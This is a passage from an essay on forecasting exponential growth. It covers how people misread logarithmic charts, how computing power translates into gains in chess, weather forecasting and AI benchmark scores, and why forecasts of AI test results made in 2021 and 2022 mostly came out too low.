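Other researchers have found that logarithmic charts confuse people. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed about 2,000 Americans the country's COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. With the linear chart, 84 percent answered correctly, compared with 41 percent with the logarithmic one, although both groups were about equally confident. Participants' forecasts of total deaths a week ahead averaged 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the logarithmic one, while the actual number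 was 54,256.

This forecast covered less than half a doubling in deaths. The journal version of the study, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, reports 39,014 deaths when the experiment began, so deaths rose by 39 percent in the week. Over so little growth, a straight line works nearly as well as an exponential curve. The experiment is good evidence that people misread logarithmic charts, but it provides little evidence about forecasts that span ten or fifteen doublings.

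Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also reported larger errors with logarithmic charts, for both real and invented case numbers. The difference disappears under the analysis they had committed to in advance, which they later rejected because it left obvious outliers in the data. They may have been right to reject it, but their case against logarithmic charts is weak because it depends on that choice. Their finding that most forecasts were too low is firmer. Across both kinds of chart, 77 percent of forecasts from real data and 72 percent of those from invented data were too low.

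Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, offer a convincing way to reconcile these results, suggesting that the logarithmic scale is worse for reading off numbers but better for seeing where a trend is going. They gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of imaginary epidemics in three countries. Asked for the number of cases on a certain day, 86 percent were right with a linear scale and 42 percent with a logarithmic one. On the logarithmic scale, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students read it as 500. Asked which of two countries' epidemics a third would follow, 96 percent were right with the logarithmic scale and 60 percent with the linear one.

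To make a numerical forecast, the students had to extend the curve and then read a number off the axis. They guessed too low on the linear scale and too high on the logarithmic one.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that a two-slide lesson helped mainly students who already knew some mathematics. Before the lesson, computer science students did no better than language students. Afterward, the computer science students' success at reading the logarithmic value rose from 35 to 89 percent, while the language students' rose only from 50 to 58 percent. Everyone answered the same questions about the same data twice, and the second set of charts had extra labels and gridlines, so it is not certain that the students could now read an ordinary newspaper chart.

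The choice of scale may matter less for opinions than for forecasts. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. All three groups supported the lockdown equally strongly.

### Reading charts of computing growth

None of these experiments used computing data, but the methods that worked are easy to apply to it. The first is to turn growth rates into doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* recommends the rule of 72, in which one divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. This works well for slow growth but badly for computing. For Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year for AI chips, the rule gives a doubling time of 1.47 years. The exact formula, where r is the growth rate as a fraction, is

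T = log 2 / log(1 + r)

This gives 1.74 years. The rule of 72 gives a slightly shorter doubling time, which over thirty years adds about three doublings and makes the forecast about nine times too high.

The next step is to count the doublings and write down the level after each one. People who find the later numbers hard to believe can instead ask when $1,000 will buy the computing power that $1 million buys now. At Moore's two-year rate, that takes ten doublings, or twenty years.

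Logarithmic charts show whether growth is steady, but the numbers should come from the calculation. On Jurvetson's chart, where each tick is a factor of 100, a point halfway between two ticks is ten times the lower one. A reader who made the Vilnius students' mistake would read it as about fifty times the lower one.

### When growth slows

These methods help people work out what follows if a trend continues, but it may not. The German students had to forecast American cases for 9 April 2020, starting from 50,000 on 25 March. Five doublings give 1.6 million, and the researchers treated low answers as a sign of bias. The United States had confirmed fewer than half a million cases by that day, so a student who calculated correctly would have forecast more than three times the confirmed number.

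Epidemics slow down because people change their behaviour and the virus eventually runs out of people to infect. Ten days after its millionth case, Schonger and Sele's imaginary epidemic would have reached about ten million people, more than the population of Switzerland.

Computing has no such fixed population to exhaust, but its growth can slow too, as it did for general-purpose processors after 2005. Someone who extended the processors' earlier 1.5-year doubling time from that year would have forecast a 2,600-fold gain in computation per dollar by 2022, while Coyle and Hampton's figures imply a gain of only 10- to 14-fold. Writing the forecast down in steps would have revealed the problem by 2008, when the predicted gain was fourfold and the actual gain was less than twofold.

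## What a doubling of computing power buys in chess, Go and weather forecasting

Predicting what computers will be able to do requires more than a correct forecast of computing power. Someone who writes down each doubling and gets the total right still needs to know how much better a chess program plays, or how much more accurate a weather forecast becomes, when the computer is twice as powerful.

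In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how computing power affected performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, predicting how proteins fold, and drilling for oil. They found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same amount to performance.

### The five fields

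The chess data run from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played full games on an IBM mainframe, to the 2019 computer championship. They measure each program's strength by its Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. The Go data use the same kind of rating but start in 1990, because little information survives about the computers that ran earlier programs.

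For weather, the researchers used temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The average error of forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017.

The data for protein folding and oil exploration are weaker. About 200 papers describe entries to the main protein-folding competition, but only five contain enough information to estimate the computing power used. For oil, Thompson and his colleagues planned to study four companies but had usable records for only one, BP. They adjusted BP's drilling success rate to account for easy wells running out first.

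| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power | Gain from one doubling | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | average error | 0.33°F less | 0.10°F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | match with real structure, 0–100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 87% |
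| Oil drilling (BP) | success rate, adjusted | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% |

A player rated 73 points above an opponent can expect to score about 60 percent in a match. Doubling a chess program's computing power gives it this advantage over the original version, and multiplying the power by ten raises its expected score to about 80 percent.

The gains are this modest because each improvement requires much more computing. If each player has ten possible moves, looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computing, so a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. In weather forecasting, halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing.

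### How much of the credit belongs to computing

The study's best-known result, that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement, comes from the last column of the table. The range includes weather forecasts up to seven days ahead. "Explains" is used in the statistical sense, which does not imply causation. Performance and computing power both rose for decades, and two rising series will correlate closely even if neither affects the other.

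Thompson and colleagues have good reasons to think that computing power causes much of the improvement. Before buying a bigger computer, NOAA tests whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast. The Deep Blue team, planning the machine that would beat Kasparov, expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, close to the 242 in the historical record.

But the percentages probably overstate computing's contribution. When the researchers compared changes from one observation to the next rather than long-run levels, computing power explained only 24 percent of the variation in Go and 3 percent in chess. They call this a stricter test, since programmers need time to make use of new hardware. A more serious problem is that programs improved along with the machines, and a regression on computing power alone attributes the gains from both to the machines. The same paper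 cites an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 desktop would have played at Kasparov's level. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a figure of 12 percent for everything other than computing.

The logarithmic relationship is better supported than the percentages, at least in chess, where both engineers' expectations and the way search works support it. In 1999, Theo Claasen of Philips Semiconductors had proposed more generally that the usefulness of a technology grows with the logarithm of its technical power.

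### From exponential growth to a straight line

Suppose that a score depends on computing power C in this way:

score = a + b × log₂ C

Here b is the gain from one doubling. If C starts at C₀ and doubles every T years, then log₂ C = log₂ C₀ + t/T, and so

score = (a + b × log₂ C₀) + (b/T) × t

The part in brackets is constant, so the score rises by b/T every year, in a straight line.

NOAA's computing power grew by 51 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, and each doubling reduced the forecast error by 0.10 degrees. The formula therefore gives an improvement of 0.06 degrees a year, or 2.7 degrees over the 45 years from 1972. The actual improvement was 2.8 degrees. In chess, the formula gives a gain of 34 Elo points a year, and the actual gain was 37.6. The agreement shows how steady the progress was, but it is not independent evidence for the formula, because b and T come from the same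 records as the result.

This weakens the argument that people who think linearly must expect too little of future computers. Someone in 1990 who had never heard of Moore's Law would have predicted the accuracy of later weather forecasts well by assuming that they would keep improving at their past rate, even while badly underestimating how powerful NOAA's computers would become.

Linear intuition is also more accurate about how a slowdown affects performance than about how it affects computing power. If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, computing power after thirty years is 97 percent lower than it would have been. For performance that rises in proportion to the number of doublings, the gain is only a third smaller, which is what most people would guess.

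Steady linear improvement still requires exponential growth in computing power. In chess, an extra 100 Elo points take about 2.6 times as much computing power. As long as the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a developer can get that increase for the same money by waiting less than three years. If prices stopped falling, every further 100 points would multiply the cost of the machine by 2.6.

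Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale, so a forecaster has to check the units before extrapolating. Elo ratings are logarithmic, since each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Each doubling of computing power multiplies a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.5, so the odds grow exponentially with the number of doublings while the rating rises linearly.

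### Tests scored from 0 to 100 percent

The formula cannot hold for long on most AI benchmarks, because it would take the score past 100 percent. The usual remedy is to apply it to the log-odds of the score instead. If p is the share of questions a system gets right, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent, about −2.9 at 5 percent and about 2.9 at 95 percent. Log-odds have no upper limit, and if they rise in a straight line, the score follows an S-curve.

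The table shows scores on a hypothetical test where systems start at 5 percent and gain one unit of log-odds a year. Beside them are two straight-line forecasts, the first made after two readings and the second made two years later.

| Year | Score on the S-curve | Line through years 0 and 1 | Line through years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | |
| 2 | 28% | 20% | 28% |
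| 3 | 51% | 27.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 74% | 35% | 75% |
| 5 | 89% | 42.5% | 98% |
| 6 | 96% | 50% | 122% |

The early forecaster predicts 27.5 percent for year 3, but the actual score is almost twice that. The later forecaster is nearly exact one year ahead and nine points too high two years ahead, and then predicts an impossible score.

Thinking exponentially does not help. Someone who sees the score rise from 5 to 12.5 percent and expects it to multiply by 2.5 every year will forecast 78 percent for year 3 and 195 percent for year 4.

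Straight-line forecasts of AI scores may still tend to be too low, because people usually make them early. Researchers build new benchmarks from tasks that current systems mostly fail, so the first scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. A forecaster who extends a straight line from those scores misjudges the shape of the curve, and can do so even with a correct estimate of how fast computing power grows.

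### How many points a doubling buys

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to estimate how training compute affects the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They adjusted the scores for guessing. Ten times the training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, so a doubling added 0.24. That raises a score of 50 percent to 56 percent, but a score of 5 percent only to 6.3 percent and a score of 95 percent only to 96 percent.

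They also break down the rise in the top score from 30 percent, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and that this alone would have added 2.9 units of log-odds, more than the actual gain of 2.5. They attribute another unit to better methods, then subtract 1.3 units because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

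That subtraction is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. If the outside estimate is too high, the model will look less efficient than it is. The result also depends on which models are used to estimate the slope. Among the larger models of major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 units, which is still most of the gain, but other causes could explain the remaining 0.8. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which do much of their computing while they answer, so their figures describe an earlier generation of systems better than the current one.

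Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the best results rather than the average. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve meant to lie above 98 percent of models with a given amount of training compute. At 10^24 operations, the curves reached 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 42 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers then tested the curves on models released later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 percent. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old curve for the same training compute, so forecasts based on it would have been too low.

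*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that the ceiling of any single benchmark matters less. It gives each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, using the values that best reproduce the actual scores through S-curves. The calculation used no information about dates or computing power, yet the capability of the leading models rose almost in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Capability also appeared to grow linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

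So the b/T formula also describes AI, once one allows for ceilings, but the rate of improvement can change. Ho and colleagues found signs that the yearly gain roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units, some months before reasoning models arrived. Their method for detecting such changes gives false alarms 38 percent of the time on simulated data, so this is weak evidence by itself. Still, a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been a little too low over the following year.

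### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict one quantity from training compute much more precisely than any test score. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of model size, of the amount of data and of training compute, with some of these trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

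L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much computing power is used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the data. On logarithmic axes, the loss minus L∞ forms a straight line with slope −α.

The exponent α is usually small. If it is 0.05, a doubling of compute removes 3.4 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes twenty doublings, or a million times the compute. That would take forty years at Moore's rate, but less than nine at the recent growth rate of training compute.

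A law for the loss is hard to convert into test scores, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a test covers one skill and often gives no credit for a partly correct answer. When a problem has several steps that must all be right, steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in the score. With ten steps, a model that gets each one right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of the problems, and a model that gets each one right 95 percent of the time solves 60 percent.

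Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tests, or 39 percent. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The set-up also mattered. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

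The 39 percent figure probably makes matters look worse than they are, because it counts a sudden take-off as irregular even if the scores follow an S-curve. One of the trendless results in the comparison of set-ups arose because the models were too similar for a trend to show.

More recent work has had better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from training compute. Earlier methods had predicted the loss first and then the score from the loss, so the errors of the two steps added up. The new formula, where Q is the share of correct answers, is

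−log Q = A / C^α

This also produces an S-shape. The Apple team fitted this curve to smaller models on twelve benchmarks and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training compute. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest, on school arithmetic problems, was 5.6 points.

That is impressive, but 6.7 times is fewer than three doublings, or a little over a year of growth at the recent pace. Krajewski and colleagues also left out results within five points of random guessing, which were too noisy to fit. Those results come from the tests where a forecaster most needs help, the ones every existing model still fails.

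*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the past results of many models, that predicts scores on 66 tests without assuming a fixed formula. The network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves, which suggests that the S-curve is a useful approximation rather than a law.

Some of the trouble may come from the experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. They saw no scaling law in their data when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but an accurate one appeared when they tried 256, even though the smallest models had only four million parameters. They still warn against extending such laws far, because small errors compound.

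### Better algorithms

The same amount of computing can produce different results depending on how it is used, which the discussion so far has ignored. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares two DeepMind language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that used the same training compute. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but learned from four times as much text. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, more than seven points above Gopher.

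Researchers usually express such gains as a saving in compute. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving in image recognition means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold saving in only three years. If efficiency doubles every S years while computing power doubles every T years, and the two multiply, the score rises each year by

b × (1/T + 1/S)

Better algorithms make the line steeper but leave it straight. If T is two years, as in Moore's law, and S is 16 months, the line is two and a half times as steep as it would be with growth in computing power alone.

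Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in computing power by the gain in algorithmic efficiency for the largest AI systems. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and a 25-fold gain in efficiency brought the growth in what they called effective compute to 7.5 million-fold. Algorithms accounted for about a fifth of the doublings, which Hernandez and Brown thought was probably an underestimate.

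Estimates for language models are higher and very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold every year, which would account for 0.3 of the 0.55 units that leading models gain. But their estimates range from no saving to a 50-fold one, depending on which family of models they use to calculate the value of extra compute. Mertens and colleagues found a smaller saving, 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, from methods that all developers share.

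Multiplying the two effects is also problematic. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half, and even with innovations they knew only from other studies, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

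Much of the missing gain appeared only at larger scales. The biggest single advance was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An older type of network needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues worked with models of at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large systems are extrapolations. If those figures are right, 1/S in the formula depends partly on T. A slowdown in computing would then flatten the line both because there would be fewer doublings and because better algorithms would save less compute.

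## Forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 and 2022 that came out too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered forecasters money to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four Junes. One was MATH, which his research group had released that year. Its problems come from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, and the best AI system could solve 6.9 percent of them. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Another benchmark was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, on which the best score was 44 percent and random guessing gets about 25 percent.

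### The first year

The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more of the money going to the later dates (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark. Forecasters gave ranges with probabilities, and the payment rule rewarded them for reporting their uncertainty honestly.

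| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper write that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely and had not expected 50 percent until 2025.

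The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published Minerva, the system with the top score, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the forecast. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had published Minerva a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. The forecast of 21 percent for 2023 would still have been too low.

Steinhardt wondered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have kept his MMLU forecast from missing, but he was fairly sure his MATH forecast would have missed regardless. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Even for 2026, they gave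 only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent.

Steinhardt had been no wiser himself. When the Hypermind forecasts came in, he was surprised at how much progress they predicted on MATH.

### The second year

Forecasters tried again in July and August 2022, knowing about Minerva. By June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent on MMLU.

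*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several sets of forecasts. Steinhardt's own were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range, so he had expected a slightly higher score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but far too low on MMLU, where their median was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt had criticised that number at the time, pointing out that a system combining the strengths of Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla would already reach about 74 percent.

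Some forecasters corrected the error within a year and others did not. Two benchmarks are too few to show who forecasts better in general, but Steinhardt published his reasoning in advance, so readers can check whether it was sound.

For MATH, he listed ways a system might improve on Minerva and guessed how many points each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, but the actual gain was larger. He later estimated that about 11 points came from GPT-4 being a bigger and better-trained model than Minerva, and about eight from training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had thought of most of these improvements but had forgotten that developers usually train bigger models on more data too.

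### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI and other threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

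The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred. The first three questions were about scores in 2024. QuALITY tests how well a system understands long passages of text.

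| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For a test score, these figures only make sense as the chance of scoring at least that high. A forecaster whose median was right would have given the actual result a 50 percent chance. The experts were therefore close on QuALITY and moderately low on MATH and MMLU, where they gave the actual results a chance of one in four or five. Only the Olympiad result really surprised them, while the superforecasters were badly off on nearly everything.

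The superforecasters' predictions were too low partly because they lacked information. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 percent. Minerva had already reached 50.3 percent. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters, unlike the AI experts, had missed this news. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by October, and at least one participant cited Hypermind's failure as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

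### Straight lines and S-curves

Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by more each year, rather than in a straight line. From 6.9 percent in 2021, their forecasts for the next four years were 12.7, 21, 31 and 52 percent, so the expected yearly gain grew from about six points to 21. In log-odds, the yearly steps are all between 0.5 and 0.9, so the forecasts roughly follow an S-curve.

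That is a sensible shape for a score that starts near zero, but the forecasters underestimated the speed. Minerva raised the log-odds by 2.6 in one year, about as much as they had expected over all four years. Exponential growth bias is not a good explanation of this forecast, although a group's median can hide individuals who did extrapolate in a straight line.

The low MMLU forecast of 2022 looks like a different mistake. The log-odds of the score had just risen by 0.97 in under a year, but Hypermind's median forecast implied a further rise of only 0.24, so the forecasters expected progress to slow to a quarter of its recent pace. This resembles the trend damping that psychologists find in other forecasts. The score was still far enough from 100 percent that the ceiling gave little reason to expect such a slowdown.

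### What extrapolation would have predicted

A forecaster who mechanically extended the trend on MATH in August 2021 would have done even worse than Hypermind's crowd, because the best score had not changed since the benchmark appeared in January. Extending the trend in accuracy as models grew would not have helped much either. Cotra and Piper quote the paper that introduced MATH, which reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms. The best score on MMLU had also stayed at 44 percent since 2020, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 23 points, while the forecasters missed by ten.

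By the summer of 2022, forecasters could have extended a trend, with mixed results. Adding another 0.97 to the log-odds for MMLU gives 85 percent for June 2023, very close to the 86.4 percent that GPT-4 achieved. The same method gives 93 percent for MATH, which is 24 points too high. Extending the scores themselves in a straight line gives 91 percent on MMLU and 94 percent on MATH, both too high. Each of these lines rests on two points, so the good result for MMLU may well be a coincidence. The estimates from Steinhardt's list of possible improvements were reasonably close on both tests.

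The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar comparison across all 38 questions in its tournament. The typical participant did worse than both a formula that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no sign that it beat the trend formula. This isn't strong support for extrapolating AI scores, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas do well on those.

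### Doubts about spending

Participants in the tournament also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million. By 2023, outside estimates suggested that at least one developer had already spent more than that. For 2030, superforecasters and experts both expected only about $100 million to $180 million.

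The teams mostly gave reasons to expect growth to stop. One team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over," and one thought that costs had been stuck at about $10 million for several years. Teams also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of text to train on, and the possibility that companies had been spending for prestige.

One team calculated that the exponential trend OpenAI had described in 2018 would lead to a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024. It rejected this projection because the sum exceeded the entire budget of even the biggest companies, and because spending had already fallen far behind the trend, since GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. Both points were correct, but the team mistakenly replaced an impossibly fast trend with a nearly flat one. Spending that started at $10 million in 2022 and grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues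 later measured, would pass $10 billion before the end of 2030.

These documents are the best evidence for the view that forecasters doubted investment would continue. But people write down the reasons they can defend, and a forecaster who had trouble imagining compound growth would be unlikely to tell their team so. Some of the reasoning also looks rather like exponential growth bias, because the lower forecasts typically took the current cost and applied what one team called "a modest multiplier". Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the computing questions, so it would help to know whether the same people gave the lowest forecasts for MATH and MMLU.

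Discussion did not correct the low forecasts. A reader of Cotra and Piper's article points out that the experts began with much higher forecasts of spending than the superforecasters, and lowered them after the two groups talked.

However, spending cannot explain why the first Hypermind forecast was too low. The forecast covered less than a year, and a somewhat larger budget would not have raised the MATH score from 7 to 50 percent.

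### Old figures for the price of computing

One question in the tournament tested belief in the extended Moore's Law almost directly. It asked forecasters to predict the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that the price would halve every 4.1 years.

This is slow but defensible. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, graphics processors had improved almost as slowly since 2015, and some teams reasonably argued that chips were approaching physical limits.

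The forecasts for 2024 were much worse because many participants took their starting price from an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that most had therefore predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than those already on the market. By 2023, the amount of computation a dollar bought was outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range. Readers who saw only the final numbers would probably have taken this for another failure to imagine exponential growth.

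### Methods that no trend contained

Google's use of methods that were absent from the earlier tests best explains the MATH result of 2022. When Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions, the published results came from GPT-2, trained further on such problems, and GPT-3, given a few examples. Researchers had tested both models without two techniques that soon became standard. One is to have the model write out its reasoning step by step, and the other is to have it solve each problem many times and take the most common answer. Google used both with its model Minerva, which it had also trained on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

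Forecasters could have allowed for the possibility of some invention, even if it is unreasonable to expect them to predict particular ones. A reader of Steinhardt's first article suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after they were published. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, so nobody knew how much scores would rise once more people did. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80 percent more than a 5 percent chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. By that standard, the forecasters' mistake was to put too narrow a range around their median of 12.7 percent, which was itself forgivable.

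New methods explain less of the gain on MMLU. GPT-4 set its record on that test after seeing five example questions, with no special technique for reasoning, and Steinhardt attributes the gain mainly to a larger model. The forecasters underestimated how much a larger model would raise the score. They also lacked information that was not yet public. A participant in both contests later wrote that they had declined to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did.

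More recently, another new method has changed a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, which it attributes to reasoning models. Developers first released such models in 2024, so forecasters in 2022 had no earlier scores to estimate their effect on difficult mathematics. Metaculus, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), recorded a best score of 94.8 percent by January 2025, while Hypermind's original forecast for that June was 52 percent.

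### Misses with a common cause

These errors are related, so counting each one separately exaggerates the evidence that forecasters almost always expect too little of AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and a better language model tends to raise all three scores at once. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to forecast too low on all three, and on the Olympiad as well.

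The superforecasters' probabilities show how much this matters. If the four results in the tournament had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. If the results always occurred together, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3 percent, or one in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give one in 500 and one in 12. The truth is somewhere in between, and probably nearer to the second figure in each case.

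The two contests were not independent of each other either. Both asked about MATH and MMLU, at least one person took part in both, and some tournament participants had read Steinhardt's account of the first.

Some other forecasts were too high. In Steinhardt's contest, progress on altered images was slower than expected. In the tournament, participants greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Those forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, for an early-stage technology that many people hoped would grow exponentially. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

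Evidence from AI forecasts outside these contests is also mixed. Cotra and Piper describe a 2016 survey in which AI researchers overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing and underestimated progress in language. Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, discusses an earlier analysis of 64 questions on the site. That analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected more progress than occurred. The review *2025 in AI predictions* found that published predictions about 2025, made from 2023 onwards, had mostly been too high. According to the review, people who publish bold near-term predictions are not a random sample. The forecasts that became famous for being wrong are not a random sample either.

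### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped that the early results would show whom to trust about the more distant future, on which the participants disagreed widely. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. Sceptical teams argued that larger models might not be enough to produce general intelligence and that earlier enthusiasts had been wrong, with one team naming Kurzweil as an example.

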